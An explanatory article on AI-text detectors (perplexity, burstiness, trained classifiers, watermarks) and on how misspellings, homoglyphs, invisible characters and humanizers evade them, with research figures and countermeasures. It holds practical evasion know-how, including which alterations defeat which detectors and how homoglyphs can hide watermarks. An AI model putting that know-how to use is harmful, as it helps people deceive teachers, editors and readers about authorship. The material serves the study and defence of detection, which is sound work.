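# Adding Human-Like Flaws to AI-Written Text to Evade Detection

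## How AI-written text is recognised

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT write fluent prose, and teachers and editors often want to know whether one wrote a given text. An AI-text detector is a program that estimates this. Some people try to hide a model's part in their writing by adding deliberate flaws, which are errors or irregularities meant to make AI-written text look human. These may be misspellings, uneven sentences, hesitations or small slips of reasoning. Other people use a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI-written text so that it passes as human writing to detectors or readers.

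Ask a chatbot about public libraries and it might write something like this invented passage:

> Public libraries play a vital role in modern communities. They provide free access to books, computers and quiet places to study. They also bring together people of different ages and backgrounds.

Somebody who wanted to pass it off as their own could turn it into this:

> Libraries matter. You get books for free, obviously, but also computers and somewhere quiet to sit, which I think people forget about untill they need it. And everyone's in there, teenagers, pensioners, the lot.

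The facts in the edited version are nearly the same, but the stock phrase about a vital role is gone, "until" is misspelled with an extra letter, and a first-person opinion has been added. The sentence lengths have changed from 9, 12 and 10 words to 2, 24 and 8.

People often call all these edits "humanizing", but they serve different aims. Cutting the stock phrase is ordinary editing, and it would improve the passage whoever wrote it. The extra letter makes the passage worse and serves only as camouflage. Adding "I think" leads the reader to picture a person with some experience of libraries.

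A change can also help a text evade a detector without making it seem more human to a reader. For example, replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter (a homoglyph) makes no visible difference, but it changes the character code that a detector processes. Creo, Hormazábal-Lagos and colleagues (2025), in *Fake It ’Til You Make It Human*, entered four methods in a competition for evading detectors. Imitating non-native English did best, followed by a mixture of typing errors and homoglyphs. Writing in the voice of an invented person, with a biography and quirks, came last.

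### Tokens and perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection, the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", which leaves 0.28 for the rest of the vocabulary.

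Language models mostly choose likely tokens when they generate text, and human writers seem to choose them less often. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is because a model learns from an enormous body of human writing and reproduces its collective habits, whereas a person writing a sentence starts from something they want to say.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

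perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | preceding words))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose a text has five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.92, −0.51, −0.69 and −1.20, which average −0.80, and exp(0.80) is about 2.2. The text is about as unpredictable as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens at each step.

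If the last word is instead an unexpected one, with a probability of 0.001 rather than 0.3, the perplexity rises to 7.0. A misspelling or an odd word choice moves a detector's score in the same way. One flaw seldom achieves much, however, because the same substitution in a text of 500 tokens would raise the perplexity by only about one per cent.

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) measured the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT had given to the same questions. With GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, the median was 44.3 for the human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. With the larger GPT-2 XL, the medians fell to 26.4 and 6.4, so the gap remained but the values changed. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, states in its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* that text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely human than not. More than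 half of the human answers in the study fall below that figure, so a perplexity means little unless one knows which model produced it.

### Two meanings of burstiness

Burstiness is how much a text varies from sentence to sentence, and people use the word for two kinds of variation. Turnitin (2024), whose plagiarism software many universities use, applies it to statistics such as sentence length. By this measure, roughening the library passage makes it far burstier, raising the standard deviation of sentence length from about 1.2 words to about 9.3.

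The other meaning of burstiness is variation in perplexity. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero's early detector computed the perplexity of each sentence and took the standard deviation of the results. GPTZero's help page also explains burstiness this way, but GPTZero's glossary defines it as variation in sentence length and structure.

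Sentence length and perplexity can vary independently. Someone can mix short and long sentences that are all equally predictable, or keep every sentence at fifteen words and put a strange word in every third. Variation in perplexity seems to have better evidence behind it than variation in sentence length. Baidya and colleagues gave a classifier more than 60 stylistic features, including sentence length, and found that variation in per-sentence perplexity was one of the most informative.

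In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the predictability of human writing fluctuates more than that of AI-written text because people occasionally choose words that a language model rates as unlikely. A text's average predictability and its fluctuation are partly separate signals, so a detector can use both. In their tests on passages of 30 to 150 words, the fluctuation signal was weak at 30 words, where a passage may contain too few unlikely words to measure it well.

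### How to read a detector's error rates

Most detectors return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of AI-written texts that the detector correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Turnitin illustrates both with 100 documents, 40 of them AI-written. If the detector flags 30 of the 40, its true-positive rate is 75%. If it also flags 3 of the 60 human-written documents, its false-positive rate is 5%.

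When most writers are honest, even a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can wrongly flag many of them. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector catches 75 of those, it also flags 45 of the 900 human essays. More than a third of the flagged essays are then human-written.

Researchers often use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

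A detector can have a good AUROC and still misclassify many texts. Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on text from another model, Mistral-7B. The classifier still ranked texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88. But it gave the human texts an average score of 0.85, where anything above 0.5 counted as AI-written, and only 57% of its classifications were correct.

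### Statistical scores

Detectors come in three kinds: statistical scores that need no training examples, classifiers trained on examples, and watermark readers. The statistical scores are based on token probabilities, and the simplest is plain perplexity. Perplexity depends on subject matter as well as authorship. A paragraph about an obscure enzyme contains many unlikely words whoever wrote it.

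Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao and colleagues, corrects for this by comparing each word with the alternatives at the same spot. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A language model processes the text and produces its probabilities for every position.
2. The program draws thousands of alternative tokens at each position, leaving the surrounding text as it is.
3. It computes (log p(text) − μ)/σ, where μ is the average log probability of the alternatives and σ is their spread.

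A text that continues "President" with "Joe" scores above the typical alternative at that point, while one that continues with a rare surname scores below it. In the 2023 experiments, machine text usually scored near 3 and human text near 0. The AUROC was 0.99 on five open models, when the model that wrote the text also scored it, and 0.93 on ChatGPT and GPT-4, where other models had to do the scoring.

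Binoculars, another widely used score, adds a second model with the same vocabulary. Creo and colleagues explain that it compares the text's perplexity with the cross-entropy between the two models, which measures how much of the surprise comes from the context. In *Who Wrote This?*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use grammar instead of token probabilities. By a language model's standards, human texts typically contain more grammatical errors than AI texts do, so their method scores a text by how much a grammar correction would change it. Deliberately added grammatical errors imitate the trait that this method measures.

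The older scores have aged badly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, ran them in November 2026 on three collections of unedited human and AI text. The AUROCs were:

| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

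On GEN, the two established methods do slightly worse than guessing, even though nobody had disguised the texts. On DetectRL-X, Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.68 but catches only 9% of AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

AI text is no longer always more predictable than human text. The AUROC of average log probability was 0.03 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which means that its text nearly always looked less predictable than human text, but 0.78 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Luo and colleagues found that very random sampling can make machine text fluctuate more than human text. This might partly explain GPT-OSS-20B's result, but I would not rely on that explanation.

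Tang and colleagues get their better results by measuring how much the earlier text helps to predict each word. Their program scores every token twice with the same model, once using all the preceding text and once using only the token immediately before. It calculates how much the full context improves the score, then subtracts the improvement expected from the model's own probabilities. The remainder tends to be higher in AI text. At a 5% false-positive rate, the method caught 80% of AI texts on average, but only 37% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. Token probabilities evidently still contain a good deal of information about authorship, even where their simple average is no longer useful.

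### Classifiers trained on examples

The big commercial detectors mostly use neural networks instead of measuring perplexity and burstiness. GPTZero replaced the two measures with deep learning in autumn 2023, and Turnitin uses a neural network because they miss many of the longer-range patterns in AI text. The popular advice to raise a text's perplexity and burstiness is therefore based on measures that GPTZero no longer uses. Following it may still change a classifier's score, but only to the extent that it alters features the classifier has learned to detect.

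A trained classifier learns from large numbers of texts with known authorship. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram, built one. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For human documents in the training set, they had language models write "mirrors", texts made to match the originals closely in content. This pairing keeps the classifier from relying on shortcuts such as differences in topic. They then ran the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human documents, added the ones it wrongly flagged as AI to the training set along with new mirrors, and trained it again.

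Emi and Spero also objected that perplexity-based detectors mistake famous texts for AI writing. A text such as the Declaration of Independence is in the models' training data, so a model predicts it almost perfectly and its perplexity is low. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, adds that such detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. Pangram sells an alternative to these detectors, but the point about memorised text follows directly from how perplexity works.

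Turnitin's classifier slides a window of five to ten sentences across a document and gives each window a score between 0 and 1. Each sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it. Turnitin counts a document as AI-generated if more than 20% of its sentences score above a threshold. It chose these cut-offs to keep the false-positive rate under 1%, and in its own test on 719,877 student papers from before 2019, the rate was 0.51%.

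Classifiers are weaker on text unlike their training examples. Baidya and colleagues trained several kinds on one collection and tested them on another. The AUROC of the best, based on the RoBERTa model, fell only from 0.999 to 0.974. A simpler classifier using 22 hand-picked features fell from 0.96 on Mistral's text to 0.63 on ChatGPT's. Deliberate flaws exploit the same weakness by making a text less like the AI examples the classifier learned from. The remedy is to add altered texts to the training set, as Turnitin did with AI-paraphrased writing in 2023.

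### Watermark readers

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company places in its model's word choices so that it can recognise the text later. In the simplest scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a program uses the previous token as the seed for a random split of the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model may choose only green tokens. Anybody who knows the splitting rule can repeat the splits and count. A person who knows nothing of the rule hits green about half the time. The test statistic is

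z = 2(G − T/2)/√T

where G is the number of green tokens and T the total. Sixteen green tokens out of sixteen give z = 4, a value that ordinary human text reaches by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

The practical version only makes green words more likely, so the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red. As a result, highly predictable passages, such as recited text or standard computer code, carry very little of the watermark.

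Scattered errors do not remove a watermark of this kind. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text, watermarked by the strict rule, in which an opponent changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. The watermark is still detectable, with a z-value of 6.3. Paraphrasing the whole text, usually with another model, is a much more serious threat because it replaces the word choices that carry the pattern.

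*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that Google applies to the text of its Gemini models. The software draws several candidate tokens and chooses among them in a knockout tournament, using random scores that depend on a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can compute these scores, which are higher for watermarked text than for other text. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, user feedback showed no loss of quality.

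Watermark detectors work only if the company that runs the model added a watermark, so a negative result is poor evidence that a person wrote the text. Their advantage is that they do not rely on differences in style between AI and human text, which may shrink as models improve.

### Earlier disguises

Alan Turing described disguising a machine with deliberate errors in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In the paper's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and gives a total that is 100 too low.

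Marketers used article-spinning software to turn one article into dozens by swapping words for synonyms, so that search engines would not treat the copies as duplicates. Similar substitutions later appeared in scientific papers, apparently to get past plagiarism checks. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov collected examples they called "tortured phrases", including "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "colossal information" for big data. A program that compared strings of words could miss the copying, but any reader who knew the field would immediately notice the odd phrases.

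GPTZero released its first detector in January 2023, and *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* (Tian) reports that it had half a million users in the first week. The same year, a Google Research study showed that a paraphrasing model could reword AI text, keep most of its meaning and get it past most detectors. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) traces the spread of online humanizers to that finding. Humanizer sellers mainly targeted students, though some targeted marketers who feared that search engines would penalise AI-written pages.

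## Typing errors and look-alike characters

Before a language model can score a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A common word such as "until" usually has its own token. The misspelling "untill" may not, in which case the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "unt" and "ill". The model then assigns a very low probability to "unt" because "until" was the likely token at that point.

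The five-token text used earlier has a perplexity of about 2.2. If an error replaces one of its tokens of probability 0.5 with a token of probability 0.001, the log probability at that position falls from −0.693 to −6.908, and the average falls from −0.803 to −2.046. The perplexity rises to exp(2.046), or about 7.7.

The extra token can raise or lower the perplexity, depending on how predictable it is. If the model gives "ill" a probability of 0.05 after "unt", the six-token text has a perplexity of 9.1. If it gives "ill" a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is only 6.2, because a predictable token brings the average probability back up. In a text of 120 tokens, two errors of this size raise the perplexity by about 11%, and six by about 36%.

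### Why look-alike characters have a larger effect

A word containing a homoglyph looks normal to a reader, but the tokenizer works from character codes in Unicode, the standard for digital text, so it splits the word as if it contained a foreign symbol. Homoglyphs probably disrupt a model more than ordinary misspellings do, because its training text includes many misspellings such as "untill" but very few English words with a Cyrillic letter in the middle.

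In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) give an example in which altering 10% of the characters changed the tokenisation 70% of the time. They also ran seven detectors on original and altered texts and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The average score fell from 0.64 on the original texts to 0.17 with 5% of the characters replaced, and to −0.01 with every replaceable character replaced.

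Homoglyphs also defeat classifiers that don't calculate perplexity. Creo and Pudasaini examined how one such classifier, ArguGPT, represents texts internally. The original human and AI texts formed two separate clusters. Once homoglyphs were added, the human and AI texts together formed a third cluster, separate from the first two, so the classifier had little basis for telling them apart.

More homoglyphs do not always make a text look more human. Two of the seven detectors, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, classified more texts as human at low replacement rates but almost all texts as AI-written at high rates.

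### The attacks of 2020 and 2024

In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested look-alike characters (homoglyphs) and misspellings against a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 text. The classifier detected 97.44% of 5,000 GPT-2 texts. This fell to 0.26% when they replaced two common vowels with homoglyphs throughout, and to 22.68% when they instead misspelled 5% of the words using Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.

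Wolff and Wolff had a small GPT-2 model rank the possible next words at each point in a text and recorded the rank of the word that followed. The average rank was 14 in AI texts, 128 in human texts and 371 in AI texts with homoglyphs. By this measure the altered texts were much less predictable than human writing, yet the classifier labeled most of the altered texts as human. Wolff and Wolff concluded that detectors of this kind learn what is typical of AI text and classify everything else as human.

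Four years later, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, tested a wider range of detectors on news-style texts of about 120 tokens. They made typing errors by inserting, deleting, substituting and transposing letters, with at most one edit per word. Two to six typing errors or homoglyphs per text pushed most of the detectors below chance. The four kinds of typing error weakened detection to a similar degree.

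The table gives each detector's AUROC before and after editing. The AUROC after editing is an average over typing errors, homoglyphs and invisible characters in various amounts, calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark reader | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeBERTa classifier, trained on the same generator's text | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SimpleAI classifier, trained on ChatGPT text | 0.88 | 0.95 |
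| OpenAI classifier (large), trained on GPT-2 text | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI classifier (base), trained on GPT-2 text | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| DetectGPT, best version | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Average log rank | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Average token probability | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Average rank | 0.68 | 0.25 |

For typing errors alone, Wang and colleagues give figures only for DetectGPT, whose best version fell from 0.85 to 0.27.

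The scores based on token probabilities became much less accurate, as expected from how they are calculated. Among the classifiers, the two OpenAI models, trained on GPT-2's text, did badly, while the two trained on newer text became slightly better at ranking the edited texts. Wang and colleagues suspect that outdated training data made the OpenAI models fragile. If they are right, typing errors are most useful against detectors that already had trouble with the text.

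The watermark survived, as the calculation by Kirchenbauer and colleagues would suggest, but larger numbers of homoglyphs can hide it. Each token determines which words are green at the next position, so a broken token disrupts the count at its own position and the next. In Creo and Pudasaini's tests, replacing 5% of the characters, which alters more than a fifth of five-letter words, hid the watermark in most texts.

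### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on open detectors find that a light sprinkling of misspellings achieves very little. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. They also did something that most earlier researchers had not done, which was to put the same flaws into the human texts. Six of the nine detectors gave these results:

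| Detector | AI texts flagged, unaltered | With misspellings | With homoglyphs | Human texts flagged, with homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 72% | 16% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, scored by GPT-Neo | 69% | 65% | 8% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, scored by GPT-2 | 38% | 33% | 61% | 70% |
| Lastde | 41% | 34% | 69% | 71% |
| RADAR | 24% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

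The small effect of misspellings seems to conflict with the 2020 and 2024 results, but much of the difference may come from the number of errors. The program meant to add misspellings found nothing to change in 22% of Shill and Nandi's documents, whereas Wolff and Wolff misspelled one word in twenty.

Fast-DetectGPT caught far fewer texts with homoglyphs when GPT-Neo did the scoring and far more when GPT-2 did, so somebody who adds homoglyphs without knowing the detector's scoring model may make detection more likely. The higher detection rate with GPT-2 doesn't help the detector's users, because the detector also flags about 70% of human texts that contain the same characters. Invisible "zero-width" characters caused even more false accusations, with a detector based on average log probability flagging 98% of human documents that contained them.

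This complicates a more encouraging result from *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026). Its detector shuffles a text and examines how the perplexity changes. It missed 0.6% of AI texts containing homoglyphs, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed 97.9%. But the study altered only the AI texts, so the detector may have been responding partly to the strange characters. Its false-positive rate on human texts with homoglyphs remains unknown.

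Evidence on commercial detectors is thinner. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of human and AI texts, tested several products as they were at the time, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. GPTZero caught 66.5% of unaltered AI texts, 65.1% of misspelled ones and 66.2% of those with homoglyphs. Originality, another commercial detector, caught 85.0% of unaltered AI texts, 78.6% of misspelled ones and 9.3% of those with homoglyphs. Spelling errors appear more effective in a preprint of March 2024, summarised in a library guide from SFCC, a US college. Various alterations cut detectors' average accuracy on AI text from 39.5% to 22.14%, and the guide lists added spelling errors among the highly effective ones.

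Commercial detectors have since improved on RAID, and Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DeBERTa-ConPara* that several now score above 99. RAID includes each text in its original form and in eleven altered versions, one with misspellings and another with homoglyphs. If the versions count equally, a detector that missed every text with homoglyphs could score no more than about 92, so these products must catch most of them. The scores are good evidence that the products can handle RAID's own alterations, but weaker evidence that they can handle heavier misspelling or text from current models. There seem to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on how well any named commercial detector handles typing errors alone.

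### Cleaning the text

Detectors can undo homoglyphs fairly easily by replacing them with ordinary letters before scoring, but not every method works. NFKC, a common form of Unicode normalisation, merges variants of the same character, such as full-width and ordinary Latin letters, but leaves a Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a different letter. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that homoglyphs let 41% of AI texts past a RoBERTa classifier. NFKC did not reduce this figure, while a table that maps homoglyphs to Latin letters reduced it to 2%.

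Using a larger table to replace look-alike characters can increase false positives. Shill and Nandi used a table of 47 pairs, along with NFKC normalization and the removal of invisible characters, and detection of texts with homoglyphs returned to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Unicode's full list of confusable characters removed more of the homoglyphs but also changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table. For example, the full list maps a look-alike capital "I" to a lower-case "l". With the full list, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human texts.

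Developers can also train a classifier on texts that contain these flaws. Mady and colleagues compared the options at a 1% false-positive rate:

- A classifier trained on cleaned text and then given uncleaned text caught 11% of AI texts with homoglyphs.
- Training on the uncleaned text raised this to 86%.
- Training on uncleaned text and cleaning each new text before scoring raised it to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

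Cleaning the training data is harmful because it turns the altered examples into exact copies of the originals. The software then discards them as duplicates, so the classifier is never trained on altered text.

### Why misspellings are harder to undo

A spelling corrector can turn "untill" back into "until", whether the error was planted or an honest writer's mistake. Spelling and grammar mistakes are part of the evidence that a person wrote a text, and the grammar-based score of Wu and colleagues depends on them. Correcting a text before scoring it would discard that evidence, but if the errors are left in, someone can fake the evidence by adding mistakes to AI-written text.

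One alternative is to limit how much any single token can affect the score. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) does this by clipping, which sets a floor under the token scores. In the five-token example, a floor equivalent to a probability of 0.05 would lower the perplexity from 7.7 to 3.5. Wang and colleagues tried a cruder version in which DetectGPT ignores the least likely tokens. This raised its AUROC on texts with typing errors from 0.27 to 0.60, still well below the original 0.85.

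Clipping can weaken detection, because people choose unlikely words more often than language models do. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, it made five of seven detectors worse at detecting unaltered AI text. Its benefit on altered text also varied by detector. When letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case, clipping raised the true-positive rate of a simple rank-based score from 22% to 53%, but raised Binoculars' rate by less than half a percentage point.

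A detector can also treat the alterations as evidence. In *Modeling the Attack*, Sai Teja and colleagues (2025) built one that cleans a text, measures how much the cleaning changed and gives the result to a classifier. This makes good sense for homoglyphs, since few people mix alphabets within an English word by accident, although text copied from elsewhere can contain odd characters. It makes much less sense for misspellings, which are common in human writing.

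### How closely added errors resemble real ones

Whether the errors resemble human ones matters in theory as well as in practice. Li and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of text, that enough editing can defeat every possible detector. For example, if no token in any context is more than 1.25 times as likely to come from the language model as from a particular human writer, replacing 20% of the tokens (1 − 1/1.25) can make the AI text statistically identical to that writer's. This works only if the replacements make up the exact difference between the model's text and the writer's, which randomly scattered misspellings don't do.

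Researchers have imitated the kinds of errors people make more carefully than where or how often people make them. Wang and colleagues based their mixture on an earlier study of English typing errors: 55.6% substitutions, 23.0% deletions, 20.3% insertions and 1.1% transpositions. They also accounted for how often each letter occurs. Wolff and Wolff used common human misspellings but put them in random words. Their 5% rate would put 25 errors in a 500-word essay, which seems high for anyone who uses a spell checker.

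Real errors probably also follow patterns that random insertion doesn't reproduce. A person who believes that "untill" is correct will tend to write it every time. Spelling checkers catch "teh" more readily than "form" typed for "from", so the errors that survive in a finished essay may differ from those in a first draft. No published study seems to directly compare deliberately added errors with genuine ones in kind, place and frequency, so it is hard to say whether a detector could learn to tell them apart. Mady and colleagues expect the task to become harder as people adapt AI systems to imitate one individual's writing, including its characteristic mistakes.

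## Uneven sentence rhythm and less predictable wording

People can also disguise AI-written text without adding errors, by varying the length of its sentences or choosing less expected words. For example, the four sentences in one passage might have 18, 20, 19 and 21 words, and those in another might have 4, 38, 11 and 25. Both passages average 19.5 words per sentence, but the standard deviation is about 1.1 words in the first and 13.1 in the second.

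*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) measures burstiness by dividing this standard deviation by the mean, so that writers of long and short sentences can be compared. The first passage scores about 6% and the second about 67%. Real AI text is seldom as even as the first passage. In *The Necessity of Imperfection* (2025), ordinary AI text scored about 44%, and text from a system built to vary its sentence lengths scored about 65%.

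### What moving the full stops changes

Both passages have 78 words, so they could contain nearly the same words with the full stops in different places. The first three sentences end after words 18, 38 and 57 in the first passage, and after words 4, 42 and 53 in the second. Converting one into the other would mean moving three full stops and repairing the grammar at the six places affected. Most of the other words would be about as predictable as before.

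If each repair lowers the text's total log probability by 0.5 and every word is one token, the average log probability falls by 6 × 0.5/78, or about 0.04, and perplexity rises by about 4%. A single misspelling that cuts one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 would raise perplexity by about 8%.

*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) defines burstiness as variation in perplexity between sentences, and the new full stops matter more under that definition. An average over 4 words varies more than an average over 38. If the log probabilities of single words vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, their averages have a standard deviation of about 0.45 across 20-word sentences and 1.0 across 4-word sentences. A few very short sentences can therefore raise this kind of burstiness even if no word becomes less predictable.

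Sentence length carries some information about authorship. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) uses the standard deviation of sentence length as one of five text features, citing earlier findings that human sentence lengths are less uniform. But AI models also differ from one another in sentence length. *SenFlow* (2026) found that in documents mixing human and AI sentences, DeepSeek's sentences were 46% to 52% shorter than the human ones around them. The gap was smaller for Kimi.

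Vocabulary may matter more than sentence length. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared research abstracts before and after a commercial humanizer rewrote them. The average sentence grew from 23.6 to 28.4 words, but this was only weakly correlated with the fall in the score from Pangram's detector (−0.12, with longer sentences going with slightly smaller falls). The study attributes the falls mainly to the loss of academic and technical wording. In *Building an AI Humanizer*, the developer Peggy claims that clustered sentence lengths were a stronger signal than vocabulary, but gives no data.

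### Why human wording fluctuates more

Luo and colleagues (2026) explain how a detector can use variation in word-by-word predictability. At each point in a text, a scoring model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary by probability. The most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, form the "head", and the rest form the "tail". In the earlier example, "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald" have a combined probability of 72% after "President", so the head would contain those three and some others.

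In Luo and colleagues' tests, human writers used tail tokens more often than Llama 2 did. The difference was large in stories and Reddit answers and smaller in news. Since tail tokens have much lower log probabilities than head tokens, each visit to the tail produces a sharp dip, and more frequent dips usually mean a larger variance. The difference in variance between human and AI text is

Δσ² = (γ_H − γ_AI)(σ²_tail − σ²_head) + [γ_H(1 − γ_H) − γ_AI(1 − γ_AI)](μ_tail − μ_head)²

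Here γ is the share of tokens in the tail, for human (H) or AI text, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the log probabilities within the head or the tail. The first term reflects the wider spread of values within the tail, and the second reflects the jumps between head and tail.

Suppose that 20% of human tokens and 10% of AI tokens fall in the tail, and that the head has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, while the tail has a mean of −6 and a variance of 4. The first term is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3, and the second is (0.16 − 0.09) × 25 = 1.75. The human text has a variance of 5.6 and the AI text 3.55. Most of the 2.05 difference comes from the jumps between head and tail.

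The formula assumes that head and tail tokens have the same means and variances in human and AI text, so only the frequency of tail tokens differs. That frequency also affects the average log probability, which in the example is −2.0 for the human text and −1.5 for the AI text, so a detector that measures only the average would detect a difference. Luo and colleagues compared several detectors' scores on stories and found that a single common factor accounted for 84% of the variation. A further 9% separated their fluctuation score from scores based on averages, which suggests that fluctuation adds a modest amount of new information.

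Their detector, SpecDetect, treats the log probabilities as a signal, splits it into frequencies and adds up the energy. By a standard result called Parseval's identity, the average energy is the variance multiplied by the number of tokens, so shuffling the log probabilities would leave the score unchanged. Ten surprising words in a row count the same as ten spread over a page, which means the score doesn't measure rhythm.

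Other detectors do use the order in which predictable and surprising words appear. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) combines the mean and variance of each token's unpredictability with measures of how it changes along the text. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) sorts tokens into levels of unpredictability and estimates how often each level follows another. It reports that AI text has a stronger tendency than human text to return to predictable words after a surprising one. Scattering odd words through AI text could give it a human-like variance without reproducing the sequences found in human text.

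### Text length and temperature

The tail rates from the example show why the fluctuation signal is weak in short texts. A 30-token text would contain about 6 tail tokens if a person wrote it and 3 if a model did. Chance typically moves these counts by about 2, so the two often overlap. At 150 tokens the expected counts are 30 and 15, and chance moves them by only 4 or 5.

Results on single sentences fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues tried to separate human sentences from GPT-3's within the same document, where sentences averaged about 20 words. Average log probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for SpecDetect. In longer passages, fluctuation-based scores improved more than average-based ones.

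Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. A higher value makes the model choose unlikely tokens, those in the tail, more often. Luo and colleagues varied it from 0.6 to 1.4, and all the detectors they tested became less accurate as it rose, although the fluctuation-based ones declined more slowly. Above 1.2, AI text could fluctuate more than human text, which reversed the ranking. In the formula, the same reversal occurs if the AI text's tail rate rises from 10% to 30% while the human rate stays at 20%, which changes the difference in variance from 2.05 to −1.55.

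Most of these experiments used Llama 2, released in 2023, to continue the first 30 tokens of a human text, which differs from asking a current chatbot for an essay. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, found that several established detectors worked well on such continuations but much worse when the same model wrote in response to instructions. They did not test SpecDetect, so it is unclear how well it works on text written in response to instructions.

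### A signal that fluctuates more in AI text

Wang, Rushing and colleagues also found that entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, fluctuates more in AI text than in human text. After "Barack" the entropy is low, because "Obama" is almost certain. If a writer uses a different word, the log probability of that word is very low, but the entropy before it is the same. Human text can therefore contain more surprising words than AI text and still have steadier entropy.

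Wang, Rushing and colleagues suggest that people spread information fairly evenly to help their readers. In AI text, uncertainty concentrates at a few branching points, often connecting words such as "however", with predictable stretches between them. To calculate their score, they measure how far each peak in entropy rises above the dips around it, average this over the text and divide by the mean entropy.

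For example, the entropies 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 have peaks that rise by 2 and 1. The total rise of 3, divided by the number of values, is 0.6, and dividing that by the mean of 1.6 gives a score of about 0.38. Adding 2 to every value doesn't change these rises but increases the mean to 3.6, so the score falls to about 0.17. A higher score indicates AI text.

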